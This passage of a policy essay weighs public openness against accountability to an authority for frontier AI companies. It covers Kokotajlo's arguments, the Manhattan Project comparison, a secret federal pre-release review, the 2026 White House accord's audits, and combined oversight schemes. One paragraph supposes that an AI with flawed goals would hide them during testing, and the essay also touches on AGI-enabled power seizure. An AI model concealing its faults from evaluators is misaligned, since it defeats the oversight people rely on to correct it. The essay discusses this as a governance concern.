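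There is good evidence that pressure to release models quickly would bias AI companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes company emails, seen by The New York Times, in which OpenAI executives called for faster testing months before the Hugging Face breach. But this pressure doesn't determine every decision. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the story about its emails appeared. Outsiders could learn of both decisions, but they usually can't tell how often companies put the schedule ahead of safety.

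Kokotajlo's worry about bias is partly technical. An AI with some kinds of faults in its goals would hide them, and a small group that wanted good news might take its good behaviour at face value. More reviewers would help only if they used different methods.

The White House might stop being a check on an AI company once the company has won the president's support. Kokotajlo thinks that even a company plotting to seize power would brief the president, because otherwise a whistleblower might alarm the government into shutting down the project. A president who had already agreed that the work was vital and must be kept from China would see the same whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the company's safety case, and would hesitate to bring in experts who might leak.

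The Trump administration gives this prediction some support. NPR reports that on 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said the race with China has no "second place". A government that thinks this way has a reason to believe reassuring news from its leading companies. But the administration has also arranged to review new models before release, so a government in the race can still do some checking.

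Kokotajlo also says little about authorities outside the White House. California's attorney general has investigated and sued OpenAI. Duball reports that the company also faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. A judge doesn't need the president's permission to hear either case. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut such a project down without the president's approval, but nobody has tested that yet.

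### The Manhattan Project comparison

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says the project was hidden from Congress partly to protect its funding, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated wartime spending, asked about one of the Manhattan Project's huge plants. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him that it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. He learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945. Meanwhile, spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs were passing designs to the Soviet Union. In 1944, however, Stimson and other officials did brief a handful of congressional leaders, who helped to get the money through without a debate.

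Those briefings fit Kokotajlo's theory well, because the legislators who learned the secret helped to keep it. The comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI is weaker in other ways. The government ran the project during a war, while private companies develop AI, sell it to the public and compete for one another's staff. These differences make secrets about AI harder to keep and give courts and state governments more ways to intervene.

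The example also doesn't directly support openness to the public. Few people would argue that the United States should have announced the bomb in 1944. If the problem was that Congress didn't know, a congressional committee with its own scientists and the power to cut off funding could have fixed it without telling the public anything.

Even if Kokotajlo is right about everything else, it follows only that somebody independent of the company and the president must be able to see what the company is doing. The best reason for choosing the public is his fear that a small group will use AGI to gain power over everyone else, including the rest of the government. Such a group could replace an official or pressure a committee, but it couldn't easily make millions of people forget what they had read. This matters much less for a mistake in testing a model on biology, where a competent agency might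 do better than the public.

Kokotajlo isn't dogmatic about any of this. He writes that he is unsure of the argument, and less sure still of his particular policies.

### Would openness speed up a race?

Kokotajlo no longer expects openness to make rivals race harder, because he believes that they are already racing about as hard as they can and that China would find out anyway. He adds that company leaders and the White House will tend to exaggerate the downsides of disclosure. Much of what he wants published, such as the arguments in a safety case, wouldn't help a rival build anything.

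American companies are also rivals, and they probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a high score on a public leaderboard could show a competitor which kind of research works and help it persuade investors to fund more. If outside researchers could use the model, a competitor might also collect its answers and train on them.

How much it matters that disclosure helps rivals depends on what the leading company would have done with its lead. Suppose it is three months ahead, and disclosure saves its closest rival one month. The company loses a third of its time for safety work if it had planned to spend the whole lead making its model safer, but none if it had planned to keep racing. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause gives some reason to worry that competition makes companies less cautious, since its chief scientist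 cited competitors who were "blazing ahead". But OpenAI paused some of its training in August even though its competitors were close.

Disclosure could also have effects in the other direction. If companies knew they would have to reveal more, they might invest less in secret methods, which could slow the whole field. A careful company would benefit from learning what a reckless one is doing, although a rule that applied to both would give the reckless one the same benefit. Nobody knows how these effects add up.

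Secrecy probably hides less from rivals than from everyone else. Investors and people in the industry hear rumours and know enough to judge them, while the public and most legislators can dismiss them as hype until a company confirms them. The argument that openness worsens racing between companies is therefore fairly weak when applied to publishing test scores and safety arguments, but much stronger when applied to publishing training methods or giving thousands of people access to an unreleased model.

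### The case for an authority

A reader who suspects that a company left out a bad result can ask the company about it, while an authority with the right powers can order the company to hand over the result and can question the staff who ran the test. A company that lies to the authority may be breaking the law.

An authority can also read information that would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, experts in weapons defence and secure computers, which no company can replicate. Suppose a model is slightly better than a search engine at explaining how to grow a particular bacterium. An official who knows that a terrorist group is trying to grow it would judge that result very differently from an academic who doesn't know this.

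OpenAI has an interest in federal oversight, since one national system could burden it less than several states' laws. It was also lobbying at the time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared the day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The point about intelligence is still true despite OpenAI's interests.

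Most importantly, an authority can stop a release. Members of the public can complain, cancel their subscriptions or vote in the next election, but these actions will not stop a model due out within days.

An authority has these abilities only if the law grants them and there is money for staff. The federal review of new models falls far short of this description. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that leading AI companies agreed in early August to a framework under which they can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Reports suggest that the framework covers only models that are both "state-of-the-art" and a "national-security risk", but according to a person familiar with the briefing, it doesn't clearly define either term. It also appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can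 download.

During the review, the government would reportedly limit access to the model, even for the company's own employees. This is promising because most rules barely address internal use. The public can't confirm this detail because the administration doesn't plan to publish the framework.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, thought a licensing regime was being developed in private. Smaller companies feared that they might have no way to get government approval for their models, and that customers would prefer models that had it.

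Secrecy also makes it hard to notice when companies persuade an authority to relax its requirements. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft of the June order behind the framework gave the government 90 days with each model. After the industry objected, the final order allowed 30. The change may have been justified, since three months is a long delay for a company. The public could compare the two versions only because Politico obtained and published the draft.

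### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
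2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and oversees the repairs.

Covering training is a strength, since many disclosure rules apply only from release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might later make sense.

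For now the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. NPR adds that the companies were already doing some of what it asks for or had promised to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called it only "a start".

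The accord also doesn't give the public access to the audits that are meant to reassure it. The four layers are supposed to give "the public confidence" in the technology, according to the wording reproduced in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But the auditors report to the board, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings, name the auditor or say what the audit covered.

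Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit an AI company or what makes an auditor independent. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then certify that they work. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so stricter standards might bring it business, but the criticism is fair. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

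By Bovens's definition, the accord creates some accountability inside each company, because a board can question and dismiss its executives, but almost no accountability to anyone outside. OpenAI's experience suggests that internal accountability may be too weak. The company already had a board safety committee when its executives reportedly disregarded the warnings about testing, and outsiders don't know whether the committee ever learned of those warnings.

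The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company falsely tells the public that it is keeping these promises, a state could argue that the statement is misleading. California already bans false statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk, so signing the accord might help a California prosecutor bring a case, even though the accord itself is only morally binding. A company could avoid much of this risk by saying as little as possible about its audits.

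### How the two principles handle five failures

Openness and accountability have different weaknesses, so this table compares them on particular problems. A captured authority is one that has come to serve the companies it supervises or to share their goals.

| Failure | Openness to the public | Accountability to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Good, if the published material reveals it, because readers know about many different fields | Fair, because officials see more but there are few of them |
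| Concealment | Poor, unless an employee speaks up or a victim notices | Good, if officials can demand records and question staff |
| Captured authority | Fair, because journalists and voters may notice and object | Poor, unless a second authority can step in |
| Hazardous information | Poor for the details, though the main result is often safe to publish | Good, if the authority can keep a secret |
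| Urgent danger | Fair, because people can protect themselves but can't stop the company | Good, if the authority has the power and staff to act within hours |

The authority does better on three of the table's five rows, but each of its "good" ratings depends on a condition that few existing bodies meet. California's Office of Emergency Services, for instance, can keep information confidential but can't demand a company's records or suspend a model under SB 53. On present evidence, openness is therefore more useful than the table suggests.

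The row on captured authorities also deserves more weight than the others. A captured authority may stop looking for errors, accept concealment and react slowly to an emergency, which would remove its advantages in the other rows. Openness has no equivalent weakness, because if one newspaper becomes too friendly with a company, other newspapers can still read the same report.

When a danger is urgent, speed matters more than how many people are informed. Suppose a company learns on Monday that thieves have stolen a model and plan to use it against hospitals on Wednesday. An agency could warn the hospitals privately and help protect them. A public announcement might reach more hospitals, but it would also push the thieves to attack sooner. If the attack had already begun, a public announcement would be better, because every hospital would need to know at once.

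### Combining the two

The earlier calculation, about an invented flawed safety report, shows why combining the two principles could be much better than using either alone. A hundred public readers found about 70% of the flaws, and somebody corrected half of those. Ten officials with the complete file found 40% and, if they always acted, corrected every flaw they found.

| Arrangement | Flaws corrected |
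|---|---|
| Public readers only | 35% |
| Officials only | 40% |
| Both, working separately | 61% |
| Both, and officials must also act on what readers find | 82% |

The large gain in the last row comes from combining the public's ability to find problems with the officials' power to fix them. If the officials were captured and never acted, the combination would fall back to 35%, while a system that relied on those officials alone would correct nothing.

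Most people in this debate favour some combination of public openness and accountability to an authority, but they disagree about how strong the authority should be. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal is near the weak end. Large developers would publish a safety framework and system cards, and certify that they were following the framework. The government's main job would be to punish companies that lied about following it. Because such lies would be illegal, existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported them. Anthropic suggested covering companies with revenue of around $100 million a year, or spending of around $1 billion on research or equipment.

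Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would soon be outdated because methods of testing models go out of date within months. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker reason to leave the government with so little to do, because an agency could update its tests faster than a legislature could. Under Anthropic's plan, a company could follow a weak framework, say so truthfully and face no penalty. Anthropic presented the plan as an interim step while others worked on better standards.

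The News International reports that Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the accord's independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. That change would give the accord an outside forum, and if the agency could impose penalties, the accord would meet most of Bovens's requirements. Desai's suggestions would address openness to the public. Auditors would disclose their conflicts of interest, and their reports would state what they had examined, left out and found.

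Representative Lori Trahan is more concerned with which authority should oversee AI. She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight in civilian hands, and said in a statement quoted in Nolan's newsletter that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would probably know less about foreign spies than the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the current federal review covers. But it could ask the NSA for help, and Congress and the press could more easily examine a civilian agency's decisions.

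Kokotajlo also belongs in this group, though he distrusts the White House. He wants the government to require companies, by regulation or executive order, to report publicly on their latest systems, but he would keep the model weights away from terrorists.

These plans mostly ask companies to be open, but the authority has to be open as well, or nobody will notice if it is captured. It could publish its rules, the number of models it reviewed, how long each review took and how often it demanded changes, and hold back only the details that would help an attacker. In an emergency it could act first and publish its reasons within a month. The current federal review keeps even its rules secret.

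The authority should also have to reply when outsiders find a serious problem, since the 82% in the table depends on it. A duty to reply could overwhelm a small agency with complaints, many of them mistaken or written by AI. The agency could screen out many weak complaints by requiring each one to cite a specific passage, test result or event, and it could answer similar complaints together. It would still have to reply to a specialist who had found a real mistake.
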